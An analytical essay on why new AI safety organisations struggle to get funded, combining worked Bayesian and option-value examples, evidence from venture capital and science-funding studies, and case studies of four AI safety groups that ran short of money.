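The calculation that favoured an acquaintance over an equally impressive stranger also favours an established organisation over a new one. Suppose again that applicants' true quality has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, and that two organisations both score 9. The established one has finished projects and old budgets to inspect, so the noise in its score has a variance (the square of the typical error) of only 3. The new one has a plan and three CVs, and its noise variance is 12. The best estimates are:

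- New: 5 + (9 − 5) × 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 6.0
- Established: 5 + (9 − 5) × 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 7.3

With a funding bar of 7, the established organisation would qualify and the new one would not, despite their equal scores. The established organisation needs a score of 8.5 to reach an estimate of 7, while even a score of 10 out of 10 would give the new one an estimate of only 6.25.

Uncertainty can also help a new organisation. If both had scored 3, the estimates would be 4.5 for the new organisation and 3.9 for the established one. Newness is a handicap here because the funding bar is well above the average applicant, so a funder needs strong evidence to believe that any applicant clears it.

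Under the same formula, raising the new organisation's score from 9 to 10 adds 0.25 to the estimate, while cutting its noise variance from 12 to 3 adds 1.3. Founders could therefore gain more from finishing one test of a public AI model than from improving their pitch.

### What a small first grant can change

The estimate of 6.0 is an average of good and bad possibilities. There is a 28 percent chance that the new organisation's true quality is above 7, in which case its expected quality is about 8.1. A funder can use a small grant to find out whether the organisation is that good.

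Suppose each point of quality means one unit of good per dollar. The funder has $50,000 to spend now and could later offer the new organisation a $600,000 renewal. It will renew only if it then rates the organisation above 7, and will otherwise spend the $600,000 on other projects at the bar. The next table compares three cases, assuming that the funder would learn little from giving another $50,000 to the established organisation, whose record is already known.

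| Use of the first $50,000 | Direct good | Expected gain from the option to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established organisation | 364,000 | – | 364,000 |
| New organisation, if the grant reveals its true quality | 300,000 | 182,000 | 482,000 |
| New organisation, if the grant makes it only as well understood as the established one | 300,000 | 71,000 | 371,000 |

The new organisation is the better choice only with the option, which lets the funder stop after a bad result and spend much more after a good one. But this advantage almost disappears in the last case, where the chance of renewal is only 19 percent, and the cost of a second investigation could easily cancel what remains. A trial grant is most valuable when the founders can produce something within a few months that clearly shows how good they are.

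This may be one reason Coefficient Giving typically starts with a small grant. The option to renew also matters only if the funder has money left and someone free to consider a renewal. Otherwise, the new organisation is back at 300,000.

### What early investors respond to

When there is little evidence about a company, investors pay close attention to its founders. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, tested this on AngelList, a website where start-ups seek money from angel investors (people who invest their own money in young companies). In the summer of 2013, they sent roughly 17,000 emails about 21 real start-ups to nearly 4,500 investors. Every email described the business idea, how much money the company wanted and how much it had already raised. The researchers randomly varied whether investors also saw the founders' backgrounds, the company's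 early revenue or user numbers, and the names of its current investors.

Investors were significantly more likely to click through to the company's page if they had seen the founders' backgrounds. On average, the other two kinds of information made no significant difference, although the least experienced investors responded to all three. A click is a weak sign of interest, but investors who clicked were 15.1 percentage points more likely to ask for an introduction and roughly 3 to 6 points more likely to invest.

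The random variation was essential. When Bernstein and colleagues analysed only the emails AngelList would have sent anyway, they overestimated the importance of all three kinds of information, because companies that look good in one respect tend to look good in others. A list of successful AI safety grants can mislead in the same way.

Investors who knew the industry, and so could judge the idea themselves, responded just as strongly to founders' backgrounds as other investors did. This suggests that founders' backgrounds are more than a clue to whether the idea is good. Bernstein's explanation, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, was that even investors who can judge an idea "aren't the ones that will execute it". *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017), the published version of the study, concludes that investing on the basis of team information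 is a rational strategy. By the same reasoning, an AI safety grantmaker with deep technical knowledge would still want to know who will run the project.

The experiment is less encouraging for founders without prestigious CVs, because AngelList showed a team's background only if it passed a threshold, such as a degree from Stanford, Harvard or MIT or a job at Google or PayPal. It therefore measured the value of well-known names, and cannot show whether investors would recognise an able founder without them. The companies were also further along than our three hypothetical founders. Fifty-seven percent had been through an incubator, and about half had already raised money, with a median of $290,000.

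Many professional investors also judge founders informally. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 889 people at 681 venture capital firms. Forty-seven percent of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing investments, and 37 percent named a business-related factor. Among firms specialising in early-stage companies, 17 percent used no quantitative measure to evaluate deals and 31 percent did not forecast cash flows.

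AI safety funders are therefore not unusual in judging new organisations without scoring sheets. Venture capitalists, however, eventually find out how well they judged, while AI safety grantmakers rarely get such clear results. In the same survey, venture capitalists reported that about a quarter of their investments lost money and almost a tenth returned ten times the original sum.

### Does a founder's past success predict the next one?

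Past success modestly predicts future success among founders backed by venture capital. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2009) followed 8,753 founders of companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 2000. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30 percent chance of succeeding again, compared with 21 percent for first-time founders and 22 percent for those who had previously failed. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010), by one of the same researchers, gives figures of 30, 18 and 20 percent for the same three groups, from a later version of the work.

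A previous success added 9 to 12 percentage points to a founder's chance of success, but 70 percent of successful founders failed to repeat it. Founders whose previous company had failed did hardly better than first-time founders. Repeat founders never made up much more than 13 percent of the sample in any year, so first-time founders must have produced most of the successes. A funder that supported only founders who had already succeeded would have a better success rate but miss most of the good organisations.

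Part of the advantage may come from reputation rather than ability. Good engineers are more willing to join a founder who has succeeded before, and customers are more willing to buy from one, so a founder who was lucky the first time could succeed again. The evidence suggests that both skill and reputation matter. Timing made a large difference in the computer industry, where 52 percent of start-ups founded in 1983 eventually went public but only 18 percent of those founded in 1985 did. Founders who had picked a good industry and year once tended to do so again, which looks like skill. Their next companies also tended to outperform competitors, which Gompers and colleagues think may be because the founders' record attracted better staff and customers.

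The same study found that companies backed by the most experienced investors were more likely to succeed, but only if their founders were first-timers or had failed before. Experienced investors may be better at choosing among unproven founders or may give them more useful help. If the same is true of grants, experienced grantmakers do the most good by spending their time on new organisations, but the shortage of grantmakers pushes them towards large grants to organisations they already know.

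AI safety has no equivalent of a stock market listing to show that a founder has succeeded. Funders could count later grants as success, but a founder may win those because of an earlier grant, so they may reflect reputation rather than ability.

### Early wins that compound

To find out whether one grant helps an applicant win the next, researchers need to compare winners and losers of equal merit. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) makes this comparison among recent PhDs who applied for €250,000 grants from the main Dutch science funder. The funder ranks applicants by score and funds everyone above a fixed line. Applicants immediately above and below that line have almost identical scores, so luck largely determines which of them get the money.

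Their careers then diverged, as the next table shows.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the first €250,000 grant. The gap was only about €40,000 after four years and kept widening.

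Bol and colleagues found that winners just above the line did no better than applicants just below it in publications, citations or a common index that combines the two, so the money doesn't seem to have helped the winners do better research. The first award may instead have impressed later reviewers, or given its winners time to write better proposals.

The losers also applied less often. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 25 percent of the narrow losers (10 out of 40) and 44 percent of the narrow winners (26 out of 59) succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of all narrow losers would have won a grant instead of 10 percent, so lower application rates account for 30 percent of the gap. If we instead keep the losers' application rate and give them the winners' success rate, that share rises to 52 percent.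 Both figures are rough, because the people who applied again may have been better than those who gave up.

American evidence also suggests that luck plays a large part in decisions near the funding cutoff. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. According to Lab Manager's *Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed*, its reviewers could tell projects in the top 20 percent from those in the bottom half, as measured by later citations. But within the top 20 percent, the best-ranked projects did little better than the lowest-ranked. A funder that can afford only half of its strong applicants will therefore refuse some that are as good as those it funds.

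The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Across 14 grant programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20 percent of applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 18 percent of those who narrowly missed. Previously funded researchers applied again more often, but reviewers did not score them any higher. Encouraging good applicants to try again may therefore matter more than hiding applicants' funding histories from reviewers.

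Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs almost nothing. AI safety funders seldom do this, though applicants who learn they narrowly missed have good reason to apply elsewhere.

Missing a first grant is probably more damaging to a new organisation than to a Dutch scientist. The narrow losers in the Dutch study were no more likely than the narrow winners to leave academia, so they could have kept working and applied again. The three founders would run out of money and have to take other jobs, leaving no organisation to apply. But AI safety funders care about whether their money funds work that would otherwise go unfunded, and some may lose interest in an organisation once others support it. That would weaken the advantage of an early win.

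A first supporter can also help an organisation hire. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues) describes another randomised experiment, on AngelList's jobs site. Job seekers were significantly more interested in a start-up when they saw that a leading investor had backed it, and the effect was stronger for younger companies. Seeing that the start-up had recently raised money had no effect. If AI safety researchers behave similarly, $50,000 from a respected funder could help recruitment more than a larger sum from an unknown one. A better team could then help the organisation win its next grant.

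### Contacts and ties

Few venture capital investments begin with a founder approaching an investor uninvited. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, over 30 percent of deals came through investors' professional networks, 20 percent from other investors and 8 percent from companies they had already invested in. Investors found almost 30 percent through their own searches, and only 10 percent came from companies that approached them. The average investor spent 22 hours of a 55-hour week networking and looking for deals.

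For every 100 companies a firm considers, it meets the managers of about 25, discusses about eight at a partners' meeting and investigates about four in depth. It makes 1.7 offers for each investment it completes, because some founders choose another investor and some deals collapse. An introduction is most useful before the first meeting, when three-quarters of companies drop out.

The survey has some weaknesses. Response rates ranged from 37 percent among University of Chicago business school alumni to 4 percent among investors contacted through a commercial database, and successful firms were probably overrepresented. Some numbers also changed between versions. In the 2016 draft, the average firm screens more than 400 companies and makes five investments a year, while in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019) the figures are 200 and four. The shares from each source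 stayed the same.

It is also unclear whether networks lead investors to better companies. Firms with many stock market listings found their deals in much the same ways as firms with few, including through contacts. Gompers and colleagues point out that the more successful firms may have had better-informed contacts.

For the three founders, the most promising result may be that investors also search on their own. Founders with no contacts can still be found if they publish work where grantmakers will see it. Early-stage investors were also more open to uninvited approaches than late-stage ones. In AI safety, founders without contacts can also apply to open calls.

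Contacts could help an applicant because the reviewer either knows more about them or favours them. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, separated these effects using almost 100,000 applications to the NIH. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so just comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would have been misleading.

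Li therefore compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members. The permanent and temporary members were similarly qualified, but permanent members had more influence. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant's work raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

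Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that scientists often publish their proposed research even if they don't get the grant. Li therefore matched applications to later papers by the same scientist and used citations to those papers to measure the applications' quality. Reviewers favoured work in their own area, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones there. If committees had treated applicants in their reviewers' areas like any others, the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

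This result gives some support to AI safety funders who rely on specialists close to the applicants. But a citation is a professional tie, and usually means the reviewer has read the applicant's work. A friend or housemate may be just as biased while knowing less about the work. The NIH committees also had 15 to 30 permanent members, who could outvote a biased colleague, whereas a single AI safety grantmaker can have far more influence over a proposal. In China, ties to reviewers seem to have done more harm. Applicants connected to panel members at the National Natural Science Foundation of China were more likely to win grants, even though their publications were of lower quality than other applicants'.

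Li's estimate also leaves out people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a student from a minority or a rural institution may decide not to enter a field that looks "very clubby". A funder that sees only its existing applicants cannot measure this loss, and AI safety funders have the same problem.

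Funders could hide applicants' names to reduce favouritism, but reviewers could then no longer use what they know about the applicants. That could hide a new organisation's best evidence, since its founders' backgrounds may be all it has. Reviewers could instead judge a short plan or sample of work without names, record a score, and only then learn who wrote it. This would help able founders with few contacts, and colleagues could see how much each score changed once the names were known.

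### The cost of investigating a small grant

Suppose a grantmaker needs 20 hours to investigate any new organisation, and each hour costs the funder $100. The investigation costs $2,000, which is 4 percent of a $50,000 grant but only 0.04 percent of a $5 million grant.

The difference is much larger when grantmakers are scarce, because time spent on one grant could have been spent investigating others. A grantmaker who spends twenty hours on each grant moves $250,000 an hour with the $5 million grant and $2,500 an hour with the $50,000 grant. Suppose the large grant does just 0.1 units more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option, which adds up to 500,000 units. To gain as much for the same work, the small grant would have to do 10 units more per dollar than the next-best option. If that option does 7 units per dollar, the small grant would have to do 17, which is above the scale's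 maximum of 10.

Coefficient Giving's $23 million per person on its AI grant teams works out to nearly $13,000 an hour over 1,800 working hours, or about $256,000 for each 20-hour investigation. A $50,000 grant is far below that amount. If the grant has a 28 percent chance of leading to a $600,000 renewal, the expected total rises to $218,000, which is much closer, but the renewal also takes time to investigate.

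A funder can make small grants worthwhile by spending less time on each. With a two-hour investigation, the $50,000 grant in the example would need to beat the next-best option by only 1 unit per dollar, so a quality of 8 would be enough. BlueDot's rapid grants work this way. But a shorter investigation makes the grantmaker's judgement noisier, which lowers the estimate for organisations with no record. Regrantors who already know the applicant partly avoid this trade-off.

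Venture capital offers only indirect evidence of how much these costs matter. Firms specialising in information technology considered 151 companies for each investment they made, while healthcare specialists considered 78. Gompers and colleagues think this may be because healthcare companies cost more to evaluate, but they also suggest that fewer people may be qualified to found one.

The way funders rank proposals can also favour large grants. The NIH funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out, regardless of how much money each requests. As Li describes, it will choose one large grant over two or three small ones even if the large one scores only slightly better. An AI safety funder that ranked projects by total expected benefit, rather than benefit per dollar, would disadvantage small organisations even more.

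### How waiting can leave a good project unfunded

A funder that has investigated a project and likes it may still hold back until others commit. Suppose the three founders need $600,000 to operate, and two funders could each give half. With the full amount, the project does 9 units of good per dollar, but with only half it fails and does none. Each funder's next-best grant does 7 units per dollar. Paying first makes sense only if the chance that the other funder will join is above 7 ÷ 9, or about 78 percent. If each funder puts that chance at 70 percent, both wait and the project gets nothing, even though both would rather have funded it together.

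Funders may also wait for each other when either could pay for the whole project. Suppose each thinks the project does 9 units of good per dollar, its own next-best grant does 7, and the other funder's next-best grant does only 4, because their priorities differ. If the second funder would have paid anyway, the first loses 3 units per dollar by paying, since it gives up a grant worth 7 and frees the second to make one worth 4. If the second would have refused, the first gains 2 units per dollar by paying. The first should therefore wait whenever it thinks the second is more than 40 percent likely to pay. The second can reason in the same way, so the founders may run out of money while two funders who like their project wait for each other.

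Both problems are smaller for an established organisation, because funders know who has supported it before, and those supporters have often already said whether they will renew. A new organisation has no past supporters, so each funder has to guess what the others will do.

When a project needs two funders, each can promise to pay only if the full $600,000 arrives, so neither risks wasting its money on an underfunded project. When either could pay alone, the funders need to tell each other what they intend and perhaps split the cost. A deadline helps in both cases because an organisation can't pay salaries with an open-ended promise.

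Studies of start-ups offer mixed evidence on whether people wait for others to commit before backing a new company. Gompers and colleagues argue that suppliers and customers may not commit to a young company until they know that others will, and that a founder's past success helps to overcome this. But in the AngelList email experiment, naming existing investors had no significant effect on whether the average investor clicked for more information. Only the least experienced investors seemed to be influenced by who else had invested. This is evidence against simple herd behaviour, but every email showed how much the company had already raised, so investors always knew whether someone else had put money in. Clicking also involves no commitment, and the reasons for waiting apply mostly to the decision to invest.

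Venture investors have a reason to move quickly that donors lack. If another firm buys the shares in a promising company, the investor who waited loses the profit. Firms make 1.7 offers for each investment they complete, which suggests that they often compete for the same companies. A donor who waits while someone else funds a good project still gets the result they wanted and keeps the money for another grant. Delays by funders could therefore hurt AI safety nonprofits more than start-ups, particularly nonprofits that no funder has yet agreed to support.

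## What organisations that ran short of money report

Most nonprofits that run out of money never publish an explanation, but four AI safety organisations have publicly explained their difficulties: the Center for AI Policy, Arkose, Apart Research and AI Safety Camp. The next table shows each one's situation when it appealed for donations.

| Organisation | Age at the time | Money it needed | Money it had | Outcome |
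|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Almost 2 years | $1.6 million a year | $150,000 in May 2025 | Closed |
| Arkose | About 18 months of activity | $200,000 to last a year | A few weeks' worth in mid-2025 | Closed |
| Apart Research | About 2½ years | $954,800 for a year | Enough to last until June 2025 | Continued with fewer staff |
| AI Safety Camp | About 5 years | $58,000 to $313,000 per camp | $99,000 in early 2024, for participants only | Continued on its smallest budget |

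AI Safety Camp was well past the three-year limit for a new organisation. Apart was just under it, but funders had supported it since 2022 and its researchers had published 22 peer-reviewed papers. So a lack of track record cannot fully explain why either organisation ran short of money.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers who wanted the US Congress to pass strict AI safety laws. When it launched, it said its first money had come from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, which distributed some of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2023.

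The Center for AI Policy raised money easily in 2024. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, recalled that several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He needed about 80 hours to find and recruit each employee, but only about one hour to raise that person's salary for a year. The centre grew to ten staff by January 2025, and then its funding fell by more than half. By May it was spending $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left, enough to pay its staff until the end of that month, with a little over for unused holiday and an orderly closure.

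Eight funders and donors had turned the centre down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang of AISTOF. Green-Lowe wrote that some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the centre was not worth funding. He complained that none offered a specific criticism, although the Open Philanthropy letter he later published questioned the centre's political skill.

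The centre's staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted their suggested changes to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. One major donor told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He replied that the centre's proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. That defence holds only if the extra good outweighs the lower chance of passing. For example, a law that would do 100 units of good and has a 1 percent chance of passing has an expected value of 1 unit, while a law that would do 10 units and has a 20 percent chance has an expected value of 2.

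A former employee later gave a more critical account. People who knew the funders had told him that the centre's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of lobbying. It had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and never agreed on a strategy, which contributed to two founding members leaving early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen in spring 2024.

A reader of the appeal suspected that donors had given easily at first because they knew and trusted Larsen. Green-Lowe came to agree that Larsen's departure was central to the shortfall, but thought funders had given it far too much weight. If donors had backed the centre mainly because of one founder, though, they had good reason to reconsider once he left. The centre closed in 2025.

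### Arkose

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, in AI safety. Its staff emailed people who had published at leading conferences and offered them a one-to-one call, which lasted 37 minutes on average. They spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose reported that 52 percent of them gave feedback, and that 78 percent of those who did said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41 percent of everyone who had a call.

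Arkose wanted $200,000, which with its remaining cash would fund a year of work and 300 to 800 more calls. That is $250 to $667 of new money per call, which would be good value if one call in twenty led a professor to change research topic, but not if most participants only read a few more papers. A form that participants fill in right after a friendly conversation can't show which of these outcomes followed. Arkose also surveyed participants six months later and offered to show potential donors summaries of individual calls, but it published few specific successes because it wanted to protect participants' privacy.

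Arkose applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. When it closed, it wrote that it had received "little to no feedback", though it had written in an earlier appeal that several funders considered it close to their bar. Both statements can be true, because an applicant can learn that it narrowly missed without learning what to improve. Arkose guessed that funders worried that a clumsy call could put a senior researcher off AI safety. Funders may also have had slightly better uses for the money.

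Arkose also asked for donations on Manifund's website, promising to return the money if the total fell short of $200,000 so that donors wouldn't pay for a project too small to operate. One reader offered $8,000 if the total came close, but Arkose later withdrew the request. With little money left, its staff decided to shut down rather than redesign their work around guesses about what funders wanted.

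### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions (hackathons) and helps the best participants turn their ideas into published papers. In its 2025 appeal, it reported raising about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. It sought $954,800 for the next 12 months, 40 percent more, mostly to pay eight staff.

When Apart Research had raised $346 on Manifund and had three weeks left, a past donor asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why an organisation with such a good record had so little in reserve. Apart replied at length in the discussion, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Its money for general running costs came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had expected the Long-Term Future Fund to renew its support because it had exceeded the requirements of its last grant. According to Apart,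 the fund manager responsible rated its application second-highest among those he handled, but the fund was itself short of money. That shortage is plausible, since the fund gave only $1.2 million to all its grantees in 2025.

Apart denied some readers' assumption that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* lists a $161,280 Open Philanthropy grant in January 2025 for monthly hackathons, about a quarter of what Apart raised that year. Apart said it had struggled to work out why Open Philanthropy would not fund its growth. Raising money for specific research projects was much easier, but that money does not pay for the staff who find and train new researchers.

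Apart also listed its own mistakes. It expanded expecting its income to keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and treated past grants as a guide to future ones. Its staff spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London, so they often learned of a grantmaker's doubts only after the decision.

The appeal partly worked. It had raised $619,921 by July 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, enough to cover almost eight months of the planned budget. In November, Apart Research had about four full-time staff and was seeking donations to hire more. It had run five hackathons since June, and the latest, organised with BlueDot, had more than 1,000 participants. Apart says it was turning away qualified applicants because it had nobody to supervise them, though a funder who had doubted the case for eight staff might see how much four could do as support for that doubt.

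### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work part-time and online on a research project, under the person who proposed the topic. It mostly serves people who live far from San Francisco and London. By early 2024 it had run eight camps for 251 participants. Six alumni, including both co-founders, worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. One of the six wrote that the camp had brought him into the field and that no other programme he knew of would have done so.

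The camp's problems began when FTX collapsed. Some of the camp's grants had come from FTX money, so the organisers froze $255,000 in case a court demanded it back. In June 2023 they froze a year of salaries for three staff. One left, and the other two ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could spend it only on payments to participants.

For the tenth camp, they estimated that $58,000 would pay two organisers for four months, with no support for teams once projects had started. A full version, which would also pay a third organiser and 160 participants, would cost $313,000. They raised only enough for something close to the cheaper version.

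One organiser gave three reasons why Open Philanthropy had not funded the camp. Open Philanthropy's grant programmes favoured university courses and selective schemes for highly talented young people, and the camp was neither. He had also heard that another group had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and he was unwilling to do the same. Finally, he had harshly criticised Open Philanthropy in public for supporting companies that were building advanced AI. He stood by the criticism but regretted some of the wording.

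There is little evidence that the criticism cost the camp a grant. The organisers had not applied to Open Philanthropy's regular programmes because they expected not to fit. Their only request was a brief one in early 2023, to replace the frozen FTX money. Open Philanthropy rejected it, but it also rejected at least one other field-building group while it was raising its bar for everyone.

The camp's organisers admitted spending little time explaining their work to funders. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track recommended $200,000 for the camp, more than three times the cost of the cheaper version. The camp had lasted long enough for different people to judge it, partly because its organisers were willing to work unpaid.

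### Running out while waiting

An organisation that eventually wins a grant can still run out of money before the grant arrives. A team that spent $50,000 a month and had $250,000 on 22 April 2026, the day applications closed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, would have run out five months later, on 22 September. The fund published its recommendations eight days after that, on 30 September.

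Donors expected to pay these grants between the announcement and the end of the year, so the team might wait another three months. The next table shows the team's cash on both dates without any money from the round. Negative amounts are bills it could not pay.

| What the team does | Money runs out | Cash on 30 September | Cash on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 September | −$13,000 | −$165,000 |
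| Gets a $50,000 bridge grant in May | 22 October | $37,000 | −$115,000 |
| Cuts spending to $35,000 a month from 1 July | Late October | $30,000 | −$75,000 |
| Gets $200,000 from a second funder in July | 22 January 2027 | $187,000 | $35,000 |

A *bridge grant* is a small, quick grant that keeps an organisation going until a funder decides on a larger one. Here, $50,000 is enough to pay the staff until the team learns the result, but only the second funder's grant lasts until the end of the year.

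If the bridge grant comes from one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, it counts towards the amount the round recommends, so the team gets money sooner but no more in total. The second funder's $200,000 would be added to that amount, unless the evaluators decided that the team now needed less.

The real deadline is earlier than the table suggests. If the team keeps one month's costs for notice pay and closing down, it has to decide by 22 August, more than five weeks before the results, whether to close. Staff may start looking for other jobs before then, as some at the Center for AI Policy did with Green-Lowe's encouragement.

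Speed also matters when choosing whom to ask for bridge funding. Manifund launched its Falcon Fund two days after the April deadline. The fund mostly offers grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week, which would suit this team. But by 29 September it had made only five grants, worth a total of $140,000.

The team could cut its costs only so far, because some work isn't worth doing below a certain size. Green-Lowe argued that two lobbyists already had to cover all 535 members of Congress, and that they lost credibility whenever the centre lacked someone to organise public support. When he offered lower salaries in 2024, the applicants had serious weaknesses. Apart, by contrast, kept its hackathons going with half the staff it had budgeted for.

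### What the four accounts have in common

Two of the organisations depended on very few funders, and even separate funds can use the same assessor. AI Safety Camp applied to both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the same person had assessed it for both. He told the organisers that he was too busy, and guessed that he was not very interested in most of their projects.

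Organisations can reduce this dependence, but slowly. Apart estimated that it takes two years to win over wealthy donors from outside the field, and large charities in other fields employ teams to do it. Dependence also explains less about the Center for AI Policy's shortfall, because it had asked many funders with different donors and views, and its eight refusals are harder to attribute to one person's taste.

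Late decisions did more harm because the organisations had small reserves. When the Center for AI Policy had one month of money left, it was waiting for a June decision from the Future of Life Institute and expected any money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September or October. A private donor's gift depended on a partner charity that was still waiting for approval from the US tax authorities. Even if every pending source had given generously, the centre's money would have lasted only until the end of 2025.

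Funders sometimes delay grants because they do not know how much money they will have. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of grants that had met its standard for funding. One applicant, who had applied in April, emailed twice over the next four months and got no reply until he complained publicly. The fund apologised. Founders may therefore wait for a grant without knowing that the funder has run short of money. Even so, Apart preferred AI safety funders to some large foundations outside the field, which it said could take a year to answer and give no feedback.

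Founders tend to read an unexplained refusal as a sign that nobody took their work seriously, and sometimes nobody had time to. Mowshowitz warned that he could not seriously investigate every application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that might be exciting, even though he worked well beyond the required hours, and that he had to rely on rules of thumb. But the former employee of the Center for AI Policy knew of no funder that had rejected the centre without at least a brief evaluation. A funder may also leave a refusal unexplained because its most useful information came from someone who asked to remain anonymous.

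The accounts include one clear example of earlier refusals discouraging a potential donor. A reader of the Center for AI Policy's appeal said he knew too little to judge its work, but would hesitate to give because every major funder had declined. He reasoned that funders usually know more than outsiders, and that a clumsy lobbying group can do harm. That is sensible for a small donor, but it means that listing the refusals probably put off some of the people the appeal was meant to persuade.

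Whether the large funders copied one another is much less clear. One commenter on Apart's appeal believed, without offering proof, that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from the Center for AI Policy and that others had followed. Another replied, also without proof, that several funders who often disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the centre and declined to fund it for their own reasons.

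Three of the four organisations also did work that at least one large funder did not favour. The Center for AI Policy lobbied for laws, AI Safety Camp hosted projects on restricting AI companies, and Apart encouraged research on topics that few others were studying. One rough estimate from 2025 is that about 2.5 percent of AI safety money went to direct lobbying, though the former employee who published it thought the share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent.

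Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and his money supported the Center for AI Policy. Good Ventures, whose founders had also invested in Anthropic, gave a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies Congress. These grants do not fit well with some readers' suspicion that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. A simpler explanation for the Center for AI Policy's shortage of money is that funders were willing to support lobbying but thought this group was not worth $1.6 million a year.

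### Compared with founders who raised money quickly

Some new organisations have had a very different experience of fundraising. Coefficient Giving approved Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, and Resolution's grant would be enough to run the Center for AI Policy for 100 years. Both organisations were new, but they had prominent leaders and planned research that Coefficient Giving already wanted.

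When an organisation seeks money matters, as well as who founded it. All four shortages came between 2023 and 2025, before Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its AI funding and the Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly doubled its own. If Arkose was just short of several funders' standards in mid-2025, it might have met one of them a year later, but nobody can check because its staff had moved on by then.

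### Why four cases cannot show how common this is

These accounts are good evidence of how an organisation runs out of money. They give dates, bank balances and the order in which hoped-for funding fell through, and some of the details reflect badly on the people who published them. They cannot show how often good organisations fail for lack of funds, because founders choose whether to publish and funders rarely reply.

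Suppose funders turn down 100 organisations, of which 20 deserved money. Ten of those 20 publish an account because they feel wronged, but only 4 of the other 80 do. Readers then see 14 accounts, 71 percent of them from organisations that deserved money. They might conclude that most refusals were mistakes, although 80 percent were correct.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a founder who hopes to apply again next year has good reason not to criticise a funder or publicise repeated refusals. Apart's representative wrote that other AI safety organisations had suddenly lost funding throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, but would not name them. If the strongest organisations keep quiet because they still expect to find money, the published cases will make refused organisations look weaker than they are.
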